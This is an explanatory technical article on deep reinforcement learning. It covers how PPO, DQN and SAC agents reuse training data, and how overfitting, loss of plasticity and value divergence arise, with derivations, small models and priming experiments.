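# Loss of plasticity and overfitting when deep reinforcement learning agents train repeatedly on the same data

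## How agents reuse data, and the terms for what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the total reward it collects from some point onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy, an estimate of future return, or both, and gradient descent adjusts their weights.

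An agent trains in a loop. It acts, records what happened, updates its networks on the record, and acts again with the changed policy. Each entry in the record, called a transition, holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. An update requires only computation, but collecting transitions can also require hours of running a physical robot. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a four-legged robot learned its gait from about two hours of real walking, and a robotic hand took 20 hours to learn to turn a valve from camera images. Researchers therefore have a reason to make more updates with each transition.

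Training repeatedly on the same data helps an agent up to a point. Beyond that, extra updates make the agent worse, and in bad cases it then learns poorly even from good new data. Researchers have blamed overfitting, a loss of plasticity (the network's ability to keep learning), and value estimates that grow without bound. These are different failures, but they can all occur in one training run, and telling them apart requires attention to how the agent reuses its data.

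### Several passes over a fresh batch: PPO

On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. The simpler ones make little use of each batch; A2C, for example, makes one gradient update and then needs new data (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to learn more from each batch. PPO trains a policy network (the actor) and a network that estimates the return from a given state (the critic). Each round of training goes as follows.

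1. The current policy, which the algorithm now keeps on file as π_old, acts for a fixed number of steps. The result is the batch, or rollout.
2. For every step the algorithm computes an advantage Â: an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected from that state.
3. The algorithm shuffles the batch, cuts it into minibatches and makes one gradient update on each. One full pass over the batch is an epoch, and PPO makes several.
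4. It discards the batch and returns to the first step.

The difficulty lies in the third step. After the first update the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, and the further it moves, the less the advantages have to do with how it now behaves. PPO's answer is the clipped objective, which it maximises:

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

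The ratio r is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It equals 1 at the first update, so clipping has no effect then. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy gave the action a probability of 10%. If the action's advantage is positive, the updates raise its probability until it reaches 12%, where the sample's gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero at 8%. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gradient remains when an action with a positive advantage has become less likely than before, and the sample still raises that action's probability.

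Clipping makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The negative average was due to one task, half cheetah, on which the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

For these tasks, each batch held 2,048 steps and each minibatch held 64, giving 32 updates per epoch and 320 over ten epochs. Minibatches were drawn without replacement within each epoch, so every transition was used in ten updates, one per epoch.

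### A store of old experience: DQN and SAC

Off-policy methods can learn from data that other policies collected, including the agent's own earlier ones. They store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random minibatches drawn from it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) built DQN this way in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a buffer that held the latest million frames of a video game and minibatches of 32. Drawing at random from the buffer reduces the amount of data the agent must collect, breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps, and averages the training data over many past policies.

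DQN has no separate policy network. It learns a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards, and it mostly plays the action with the highest Q-value. The training target for Q(s, a) is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state and the bar marks the target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network that later versions use for stability. Only r comes from the environment. The rest is the network's own estimate, which makes y a bootstrapped target. As Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets in supervised learning are fixed before learning begins, while these depend on the network's weights.

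SAC, the algorithm behind the walking robot, adapts the idea to continuous actions such as motor positions, where the agent cannot simply try every action and take the maximum. An actor network proposes the next action a′ instead, and the target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\left(\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates because Q-networks tend to overestimate. The term with α rewards the policy for staying random. In the standard settings, the agent takes one step in the environment, stores the transition in a buffer that holds a million transitions, and draws 256 from the buffer. It uses these to update both Q-networks, shift the actor towards actions that the Q-networks rate highly, and adjust α. It then moves the target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current Q-networks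 before taking the next step.

How often an agent reuses the data in its buffer depends on the replay ratio, also called the update-to-data ratio, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines as the number of gradient updates per environment transition. DQN's standard ratio since 2015 has been 0.25, or one update for every four steps, and SAC's is 1. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) describes ratios of 4 or more as common in top-performing agents. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead uses 0.125, half of DQN's ratio, on the reasoning that the buffer then holds more transitions from each policy and the learning problem shifts less.

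### Draws per transition

The replay ratio does not account for minibatch size, and PPO users rarely report one. Data reuse in PPO and in agents with a replay buffer can be compared by the average number of times a transition is used in an update. Over T steps, an agent with replay ratio R and minibatch size B makes RT updates and draws RTB samples from T transitions, so the average is R × B. For PPO, this product equals the number of epochs.

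| Setting | Updates per environment step | Minibatch size | Draws per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, simulated robotics, 10 epochs | 0.16 | 64 | 10 |
| PPO, Atari games, 3 epochs | 0.012 | 256 | 3 |
| DQN | 0.25 | 32 | 8 |
| SAC | 1 | 256 | 256 |

A larger buffer doesn't change the average number of draws per transition, but spreads them over a longer time. Early transitions are still drawn more often than later ones, because the buffer holds few others while it is filling. In a SAC run of a million steps that overwrites nothing, the transition from step t is drawn about 256 × ln(1,000,000/t) times on average. That is roughly 1,770 draws for the transition from step 1,000, 177 for one from the middle of the run, and 27 for one from step 900,000. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this uneven exposure as one reason early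 data can have an outsized influence.

PPO and SAC return to a transition at very different intervals, which is one reason the table doesn't show that SAC trains 25 times as intensively on its data. PPO returns to a transition about every 32 updates and stops using it after 320. SAC with a full buffer returns to a given transition about once every 3,900 updates and trains on much other data in between.

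PPO and SAC also differ in what they train towards when they reuse data. PPO computes the advantages once per batch, so all ten epochs use the same estimates, including their noise. SAC recomputes the target each time it draws a transition, using newer networks and a freshly sampled next action, so the regression problem is somewhat different on the hundredth draw than on the first. This makes the network less likely to memorise any one target, but it also means that the targets depend on the network's own changing estimates.

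Data is stale when it comes from a policy that the current one has moved away from. PPO's data is never more than 320 updates old, and PPO uses the probability ratio and clipping to deal with its staleness. By the count of Fedus and colleagues, the oldest transition in DQN's buffer is 250,000 updates old. In SAC's buffer it would be a million. Neither DQN nor SAC needs a probability ratio, because a stored reward and next state remain valid whichever policy produced them, and the target uses the next action that the agent would now prefer. The mix of situations in the buffer does go stale, though, and may no longer resemble those that the agent now meets.

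With those reservations, raising the number of epochs in PPO is the counterpart of raising the replay ratio in SAC or DQN. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) treat the two as analogous in *No Representation, No Trust*.

### Overfitting, loss of plasticity, value divergence

Overfitting, in its ordinary statistical sense, means that the network fits the particular samples it has seen, including their noise, and predicts worse on unseen data. In PPO, a mediocre action followed by good luck gets a positive advantage, and each of ten passes over the batch makes that action more likely, up to the clipping limit. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measure overfitting in value networks directly, using the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the Q-value and its bootstrapped target. They hold some transitions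 back from training, and a TD error that is low on the training transitions but high on the rest indicates overfitting. This measure is harder to interpret than its counterpart in supervised learning because the targets move during training, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the amount of overfitting hard to quantify.

Loss of plasticity concerns what the network can still learn, whatever its present predictions are like. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, reduce the many definitions in circulation to one comparison. Take the used network and a freshly initialised copy, train both on the same new task with the same optimiser and budget, and subtract the second loss from the first:

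$$\text{loss of plasticity}=c\big(O(\theta_{\text{used}})\big)-c\big(O(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big)$$

Here O stands for the training procedure and c for the error on the new task. A positive result means that the network's earlier training now hinders its learning.

The new task can go badly in two ways. The network may be unable to fit the new data, or it may fit them well and still predict poorly on further data of the same kind. Klein and colleagues call the two abilities trainability and generalisability, and one can decline without the other. The survey describes image-classification experiments by Lee and colleagues in which networks pre-trained under changing conditions kept a high training accuracy on the later task while their test error worsened. Juliani and Ash, working with PPO, saw both abilities decline. A network that fits new data but generalises badly from them looks much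 like an overfitted one, which is partly why the literature mixes up the terms. The cause is different, however, because the harm comes from earlier training, and a fresh network given the same new data would do better.

Value divergence, in which Q-values grow far beyond any return the task allows, is the easiest of the failures to recognise. On the DeepMind Control tasks, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no discounted return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for randomness, an estimate in the thousands must be wrong, and no validation set is needed to detect it. Bootstrapping makes such growth possible because an overestimate for the next state raises the target for the current one. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, distinguish divergence from overfitting on the grounds that a diverged network is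 wrong even on its training data, where an overfitted network's values would be correct.

Nikishin and colleagues coined the well-known term "primacy bias" for overfitting to early experience that damages later learning. In their definition, overfitting is the cause and the effect is something close to lost plasticity. Hussing and colleagues call the definition "fairly broad", and one of the main disputes is whether overfitting is in fact the cause.

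### Looking inside the network

Comparing an agent with a fresh network at every stage of training is expensive, so researchers also track cheaper signs of trouble.

The simplest is the share of dormant units, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For unit i in a layer of H units, with activation h(x) on input x, the score is

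$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

and the unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. Scores average 1 within a layer, so at τ = 0.1 a dormant unit is one with no more than a tenth of its layer's average activity. At τ = 0 it is completely silent. Because the score is relative, a layer whose activations all shrink together shows no dormancy. The score also misses units that are stuck at a high value. Klein and colleagues give the example of a tanh unit whose output stays close to one whatever the input: it carries almost no information, and it is not dormant.

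Feature rank looks at the last hidden layer as a whole. Feed N states through the network and stack the layer's outputs, the features, into a matrix Φ with one row per state. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of that matrix measure how much the features extend in each of D directions. Moalla and colleagues take the smallest number of directions that accounts for 99% of the total:

$$\text{rank}(\Phi)=\min\left\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2}>0.99\right\}$$

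If the rank is low, the network maps different states to nearly the same features, and the final layer can hardly assign them different values or actions. The formula for the rank has several versions. Klein and colleagues give one without the squares. For singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, the squared version yields a rank of 3 and the unsquared one a rank of 4. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) instead counts the singular values of Φ/√N that exceed a fixed threshold ε. This count also falls when all of a network's features shrink towards zero, which the other two versions don't detect because they divide by the total. At best, therefore, only trends in rank can be compared across papers.

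Capacity loss comes closest to plasticity itself. Lyle and colleagues take a checkpoint of the agent's network at some point in training, with weights θ, and train it on a target function f that has nothing to do with the task. The measure is the error that remains:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left(g_{\theta'}(x)-f(x)\right)^2\right],\qquad \theta'=O(\theta,f)$$

In their experiments, f was the output of a randomly initialised network, the inputs x came from the replay buffer, and the budget was 50,000 training steps. A higher error is worse. The target is unrelated to the agent's task because the agent's own targets would be misleading. In a game where rewards almost never occur, a network that can only output zero fits its bootstrapped targets perfectly but cannot learn anything further. Moalla and colleagues use the same test on PPO, with data collected by the random network,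 and measure the actor's error as the divergence between its action probabilities and the random network's. Both versions test only how well a network can fit targets, so a network that has kept its trainability but lost its ability to generalise could pass.

### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from a few test suites. Atari is a collection of old console games with screen images as input and a small set of discrete actions. A full DQN run lasts 200 million frames. The Atari 100k benchmark uses 26 of the games and allows only 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, so agents that do well on it tend to have high replay ratios. In the DeepMind Control Suite, agents use continuous actions to move simulated bodies, from simple fingers and hoppers to a dog with 38 action dimensions. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the highest possible undiscounted return is 1,000. MuJoCo is the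 physics simulator that the Control Suite runs on, but as a benchmark name it usually means an older set of locomotion tasks, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper. PPO and SAC both became well known for their results on these tasks, which the Control Suite has since largely replaced.

Results vary widely between games and between runs with different random seeds, so the choice of average matters. On Atari, researchers first rescale each score so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1. Many then report the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks and averages the middle half. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the ordinary mean, and the median does not reflect how good or bad the other results are. For SPR, a strong agent on Atari 100k, Nikishin and colleagues report a mean of 0.578, a median of 0.433 and an interquartile mean of 0.380 from the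 same runs.

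## Why repeated updates can do harm: derivations and small models

Small models show step by step how repeated updates could produce the failures described above. Each isolates one mechanism using a few states, a linear network or an exact formula.

### Uneven exposure to early data

Suppose an agent keeps every transition and samples uniformly from its buffer. At step t the buffer holds t transitions, so each draw picks transition i with probability 1/t. With replay ratio r and minibatch size b the agent makes rb draws per step. Summing from step i, when the transition arrives, to step T gives the expected number of draws:

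$$\mathbb{E}[n_i]=rb\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t}\approx rb\,\ln\frac{T}{i}$$

With r = 1, b = 256 and T = 1,000,000, this gives the SAC counts quoted earlier, such as 1,770 draws for transition 1,000. The first tenth of the transitions accounts for 33% of all draws and the last tenth for 0.5%. *Regularly Updated Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2020) contains an early version of the calculation, and Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove bounds of the same logarithmic form in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*.

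The formula assumes a buffer that never overwrites data. Once a smaller buffer is full, each new transition stays for a fixed number of steps and is drawn rb times on average before it is overwritten, so the skew affects only data from the filling phase.

Raising the replay ratio multiplies how often each transition is sampled by the same factor. An agent with a replay ratio of 8 trains eight times as much on all its data as an agent with a ratio of 1, but it doesn't favour early data any more. So uneven exposure can help explain the harm from a high replay ratio only if some damage also depends on the absolute number of updates.

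Kang and colleagues argue that resets leave the imbalance in place because the agent still samples old transitions more often. This is true of counts over the whole run, but a freshly initialised network has not been trained on the earlier draws. If the SAC agent above resets at step 800,000, its new network trains on each transition collected before the reset about 57 times by the end of the run, whether the transition dates from step 1,000 or step 700,000. Kang and colleagues also found that, in a SAC agent with a replay ratio of 10 and seven resets, the critic's error on the newest data still rose late in training. They attribute this to overfitting on early data, but the newest data would tend to have the largest error anyway because it has had the fewest updates.

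*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against exposure as a sufficient cause. It compared uniform sampling with sampling that favours recent data on 13 simulated humanoid tasks, varying the replay ratio from 1/16 to 2 and the minibatch size from 16 to 256. Favouring recent data helped most when reuse was light, and made little difference at the top of both ranges. If too much training on old data were the main problem, it should have helped most when reuse was heavy. Korniak and colleagues explain that with many draws per step, even uniform sampling includes plenty of recent transitions. They tested replay ratios well short of the 10 that Kang and colleagues used, so the results could still differ with heavier reuse.

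### Fitting noise, and passing it on

The next illustration is this reference's own. A state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0. The agent has tried each action once and stored one noisy return for it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its estimates start at 0, and each update moves every estimate a tenth of the way towards its stored sample x. After n updates the estimates are

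$$Q_n(a)=(1-0.9^n)\,x_a$$

The largest of ten such samples averages about 1.54, so the agent overestimates the action it rates highest by 1.54 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The last column shows the error if the agent instead collected a fresh sample of every action before each update.

| Updates | Error, same samples reused | Error, fresh samples each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
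| 50 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

The first update has the same effect whether later updates use fresh samples or reuse the same one. After that, the noise in fresh samples partly cancels out, while each repeated update on one sample adds almost the same noise again.

Bootstrapping then carries the error to other states. If an earlier state leads to this one with a reward of 0, its target is γ times the highest Q-value in this state. With γ = 0.99, the target is about 1.5 where the correct value is 0, even though this transition's reward has no noise. If the earlier state also has ten actions with one noisy reward each, taking the maximum there adds another 1.54. Along a chain of ten such states, fitting the data completely overestimates the first state's value by 14.7.

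However long the chain, this error cannot exceed 1.54/(1 − γ), or 154. A standard textbook example with two states and a single shared weight w shows how an error can grow without bound. The first state's estimated value is w and the second's is 2w. All rewards are 0, so the right answer is w = 0. If the agent keeps training on the step from the first state to the second, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, and an update with step size 0.1 turns w into 1.098w. Fifty updates multiply the error by 107. The error grows even without noise in the data because each update moves the target further than it moves the first state's estimate. A delayed target network slows this growth but does not stop it. Training on transitions out of the second state would pull w back down, so whether the values diverge depends on which transitions the agent trains on.

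The noise model leaves out the main way ordinary training corrects overestimates, which is that the agent is likely to choose the overrated action next, and a fresh sample will then lower the estimate. The effect of the noise therefore depends on the number of updates between samples, which grows with the replay ratio. The model also gives each action its own estimate, whereas a network shares weights between states and actions. This sharing can average out noise or, as in the two-state example, increase the error. SAC also counters overestimation by using the lower of two Q-values.

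### Low feature rank from bootstrapped targets

Repeated updates might also damage the network's features. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that bootstrapping lowers feature rank even when the data are good. Their analysis replaces Q-learning with rounds of regression on a fixed dataset, for a fixed policy. Each round fits a new Q to the targets R + γPQ, where R lists the rewards, P averages over what comes next, and Q is the previous round's result. A network that trains for a limited time fits its targets only approximately. The first version of the argument treats this as kernel regression, in which fitting multiplies the targets by a smoothing matrix A. Starting from Q = 0, k rounds give

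$$Q_k=A\,M_k R,\qquad M_k=I+S+S^2+\dots+S^{k-1},\qquad S=\gamma PA$$

Along a direction that S multiplies by λ, M_k multiplies by (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.95, this factor is 1 after one round, 8.0 after ten and 19.9 after a hundred. For λ = 0.1, it is 1 after one round and 1.1 after both ten and a hundred. The direction with the larger λ comes to dominate, and the effective rank of M_k falls. Kumar and colleagues prove that it falls in every round if S is positive semidefinite. If S is only normal (has perpendicular eigenvectors), they prove that it falls along an infinite sequence of rounds, but it may rise in between.

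This theorem is weaker than it may look, because the imbalance levels off (at a ratio of 18 in the example) and the rank of M_k can fall even when learning succeeds. The same arithmetic applies when A is the identity matrix, in which case each round fits its targets perfectly and the estimates converge to the correct values.

The second version says more about harm. It uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear activations. Under gradient descent, the singular values σ of its feature weights change at a rate proportional to

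$$(\sigma^2)^{\,1-\frac{1}{N-1}}$$

times a term for how well the error gradient lines up with that direction, where N ≥ 3 is the number of layers. With three layers the first factor is simply σ, so large singular values grow faster than small ones and the features concentrate in a few directions. Ordinary supervised learning has the same tendency, often to its benefit, but its targets stay put. With bootstrapping, the next targets come partly from the network whose features have just narrowed. Near convergence they almost equal its current outputs, and fitting them creates little pressure to recover the lost directions. More rounds then compound the loss.

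To prove this, Kumar and colleagues replace gradient descent's bias toward low rank, whose exact form is unknown, with an explicit penalty on rank. They also assume that the network can represent every target exactly and that all layers except the last share their singular values. Their proof leaves out exploration, a changing policy and nonlinear units. Still, two of their controlled experiments support the role of bootstrapping. Feature rank did not collapse when they trained on complete observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, and it collapsed in a small gridworld even when they reinitialised the network before every round.

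High rank does not guarantee that a network can learn, either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer network on n inputs whose effective feature rank is n − 2, close to the maximum. The new task has a target of 1 on one input, −1 on another and 0 on the rest, and the features are all zero on the two inputs with nonzero targets. The output weights are also zero, so every gradient is zero, and the network cannot learn at any learning rate or minibatch size. On the same task, a sufficiently wide random network removes almost all of the error in a single step. The construction is deliberately artificial, but it shows that plasticity cannot be inferred from high rank alone, because rank does not depend on the new targets.

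*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that standard gradient methods cannot escape two other traps: states with frozen units, whose activations have saturated, and states with cloned units, which duplicate each other. For example, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. The paper also derives a tension between rank and plasticity, in which properties that researchers usually consider good for generalisation push a network towards these traps.

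### Growing weights, silent units and large targets

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) distinguish several mechanisms of plasticity loss in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They call two mechanisms independent if, in some learning problem, one can cause plasticity loss even when the other is completely removed. Mechanisms that are independent in this sense can still interact.

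Repeated updates can do harm by making the weights grow. Large weights are associated with a more sharply curved loss, which makes training unstable. They can also saturate parts of the network, so that an update of a given size changes the output less. When weights grow at different rates in different layers, the same learning rate becomes too large for one layer and too small for another. Klein and colleagues describe another possibility from the literature, that the gradients for different inputs become sparse or nearly parallel.

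Another is a shift in the inputs to a layer's units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its input is negative for all the data, its output and gradient are both zero, and its incoming weights stop changing. Lyle and colleagues traced how this happens when a network that has memorised one set of random image labels has to learn another:

1. The network's first gain comes from becoming less confident in its old, now wrong, answers.
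2. It does so mostly by shrinking its features, which pushes many units' inputs down on all the data at once.
3. The optimiser, Adam, scales its steps by a running record of past gradients. That record is out of date, so the steps are far too large.
4. Within a handful of steps, some units have gone silent.

Resetting Adam's stored state at the switch roughly halved the number of silent units. A ReLU unit can also fail in the opposite way, when its input is always positive. It then passes both its input and its gradients through unchanged, so it acts as a linear unit, and counts of dormant units don't include it.

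The third route, large targets, bears most directly on value learning. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets with a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 added, then on new random targets. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second. Scaling up targets whose mean was zero had no comparable effect, so the damage comes from a large mean. In these experiments, the networks devoted one direction of their features to the constant, although they could have stored it in the output bias. Without normalisation, raising the mean from 0 to 100 increased the largest singular value of the features from around 10³ to around 10⁸, far above all the others. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.99 has values of about 100, so succeeding at a task can be enough to produce targets like these. Diverging values would produce much larger targets,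 which is one way that value divergence could lead to a loss of plasticity.

Most of these experiments used supervised tasks with imposed changes, and none varied how often the network reused its data. In reinforcement learning, the targets change on their own as the policy improves, and extra updates give each mechanism more steps to act. However, the experiments do not establish how much of the harm from reuse comes from these mechanisms.

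### Stale data and the policy-improvement bound

For PPO, the cost of reuse also depends on how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the batch. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a lower bound on the change in expected return J when a new policy π′ replaces the old policy π:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(G-\frac{2\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\,D\right)$$

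Here G is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted and the old policy's true values as the baseline. D is the average total-variation distance between the two policies over the same states. In a single state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the actions' probabilities, so it equals 0.1 if 10% of the probability has moved from some actions to others. C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. PPO uses the batch to try to raise the first term, G. The penalty accounts for the new policy visiting different states, about which the batch may contain little information.

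For a small change of policy, the first term grows roughly in proportion to the change. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the change, because C also starts at zero and grows. The first few updates on a batch can bring a guaranteed improvement, but later ones increase the penalty faster than the gain. Extra epochs are safe only as long as they don't move the policy much further.

The bound is very strict. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198, and since G can't exceed C, the guarantee disappears once the average total-variation distance reaches 1/198, or about 0.5%. Probability ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 allow a distance of up to 10%, about twenty times as much. PPO often improves at such distances, so the bound shows the direction of the effect but is of little use for choosing the number of epochs.

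An older version in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) also uses total variation, and the idealised algorithm built on it assumes exact advantages. PPO estimates them from a finite batch. Over many epochs, the estimated first term can keep rising because the policy is fitting noise, while its true value stays flat or falls.

Keeping older batches as well creates a further problem. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for PPO with a window of several recent batches, whose advantages come from earlier policies. The bounds contain penalties that no update to the current policy can reduce, so the paper recommends keeping the policies in the window close together. None of these bounds covers the network's later ability to learn, because they compare two policies without accounting for how the updates changed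 the network's features.

### Why clipping can fail

Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves, but it applies to each sample separately, and updates on other states can still change a clipped sample's probability through the shared weights. Moalla and colleagues point out that clipping therefore relies on updates for different states being nearly orthogonal, so that they hardly interfere with each other.

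Their model takes the opposite extreme, a network with only one live feature. The policy chooses between two actions, and the probability of the first is

$$\pi(a_1\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\phi(s)}}$$

where φ(s) is the state's feature and z is the difference between the two output weights. Moalla and colleagues proved the direction of the interference and simulated it with their own settings; the numbers here are a separate worked example. Let state x have the feature 1 and state y the feature 2. Start at z = 0, so that both probabilities are 0.5, and let the first action have a positive advantage in both states. With a clip range of 0.2, each ratio should stop at 1.2, a probability of 0.6. Small updates raise z as follows.

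| Stage | z | Ratio in state x | Ratio in state y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| State y reaches its limit | 0.203 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| State x reaches its limit | 0.405 | 1.20 | 1.38 |

From the second row on, state y contributes no gradient. State x is still below its own limit, so its gradient keeps raising z, which increases the probability in state y to 0.69 and the ratio there to about 1.38. If state y's feature were 3 instead of 2, its ratio would reach 1.54. If the two features have opposite signs, an update that makes the action more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other, even though the action's advantage is positive in both.

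Extra epochs matter because they give state x time to reach its limit. After a single small update, both ratios would still be close to 1. The model also connects the earlier mechanisms to PPO. When feature rank collapses or most units become inactive, the features of different states become nearly parallel, and so do their gradients. A poor representation then weakens the safeguard that should prevent further large changes. Moalla and colleagues look for this feedback in full PPO agents.

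The model holds the features fixed and starts from a network that has already collapsed, so it cannot explain the collapse. It also has only two states, with advantages of the same sign. In a real batch, updates from states with negative advantages push the other way, and a network with many active features can change its action probabilities in one state while barely affecting another.

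## Experiments that overtrain an agent on its first data

Experimenters can separate the possible causes of harm by concentrating the damage in a short period. They let an agent collect a little data, update it a very large number of times on that data, and then return to normal training to see whether the agent recovers.

### Heavy priming and the buffer transplant

Nikishin and colleagues introduced this design under the name heavy priming. They trained two copies of SAC on quadruped-run, a Control Suite task where a four-legged body has to run. One copy made the standard one update per step. The other collected 100 transitions, less than a single episode, and made 100,000 updates on them before continuing at one update per step. After almost a million new transitions, the primed agent had still not recovered. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, barely changed the result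 at any of eleven strengths from 0.00001 to 1.

One possible explanation for the failure is that a badly trained agent acts badly, so its new data may be too poor to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with a second experiment on the same task. They trained a SAC agent with 9 updates per step, which performed poorly. Then they initialised the same agent from scratch and started it with the failed agent's replay buffer. Over ten runs, the new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible on the task.

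Bad data therefore cannot be the whole cause, because the failed agent's buffer already held enough data for a fresh network to make rapid progress. A replay ratio of 9 is not harmful in itself either. The difference was that the original agent made its early updates on a small buffer, while its replacement trained on a large and varied one from the start. The new agent also kept collecting its own data, so the experiment does not show that the old data alone would have been enough.

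The transplant does not show why the old network could not use the data. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, but a network that had lost plasticity, or one whose Q-values had diverged, would also fail where a fresh one succeeds. Their paper reports a run of DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, in which the Q-values diverged and had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. They treated this as a separate failure that resets also repair.

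### Values that explode on the training data

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on finger-spin, a simpler task, and looked at the Q-values. SAC collected 1,000 random transitions, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds.

During priming, the average Q-value on the stored transitions started at a reasonable level and then exploded. No discounted return on this task can exceed 100, but the Q-value axis in the chart published by Hussing and colleagues runs to ten million. Longer priming led to larger Q-values and to lower returns afterwards. Many of the primed agents eventually learned, but they started later if they had been primed for longer.

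This seems to contradict Nikishin and colleagues, who called the damage unrecoverable, but the two experiments overtrained their agents to quite different degrees. Both used SAC with minibatches of 256, which gives the following intensities.

| Priming | Updates per stored transition | Draws per transition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transitions, 100,000 updates | 1,000 | 256,000 |
| 1,000 transitions, 100,000 updates | 100 | 25,600 |
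| 1,000 transitions, 25,000 updates | 25 | 6,400 |

The heaviest priming in the replication was a tenth as intense as in the original, and the task was easier. The replication shows that a primed agent can recover, but not that the quadruped agent would have recovered with more time.

After priming, some agents had to unlearn the inflated values before they made progress. In other runs, the values dropped abruptly from very high to very low, and feature rank fell with them. Some of these networks regained their rank once new data contradicted the old estimates, while others stayed at a low rank and stopped learning. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this last outcome explains the total failure in the original experiment, perhaps because a collapsed policy collects little new data. If so, the values diverged first, and a loss of plasticity then kept the agent from recovering. The evidence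 for this order is thin because the paper plots only three seeds, each with 75,000 priming updates.

### What drives the divergence

The next actions in SAC's bootstrapped targets come from the current policy, which the agent never tries out during priming. Hussing and colleagues suspected that overestimates of such unseen actions set off the divergence. To test this, they added a term to the actor's loss that kept its actions close to those in the buffer. The Q-values still diverged, but much less, so unseen actions are an important part of the cause. The constraint is a poor remedy in normal training because it stops the agent from exploring.

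They also tried two standard forms of regularisation, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both reduced the divergence without removing it. Dropout restored a good part of the final return, and weight decay restored less. This ranking changed with ELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU. Both methods then controlled the values better, but dropout led to much lower returns. Nikishin and colleagues had seen no benefit from weight decay, possibly because their priming was much heavier.

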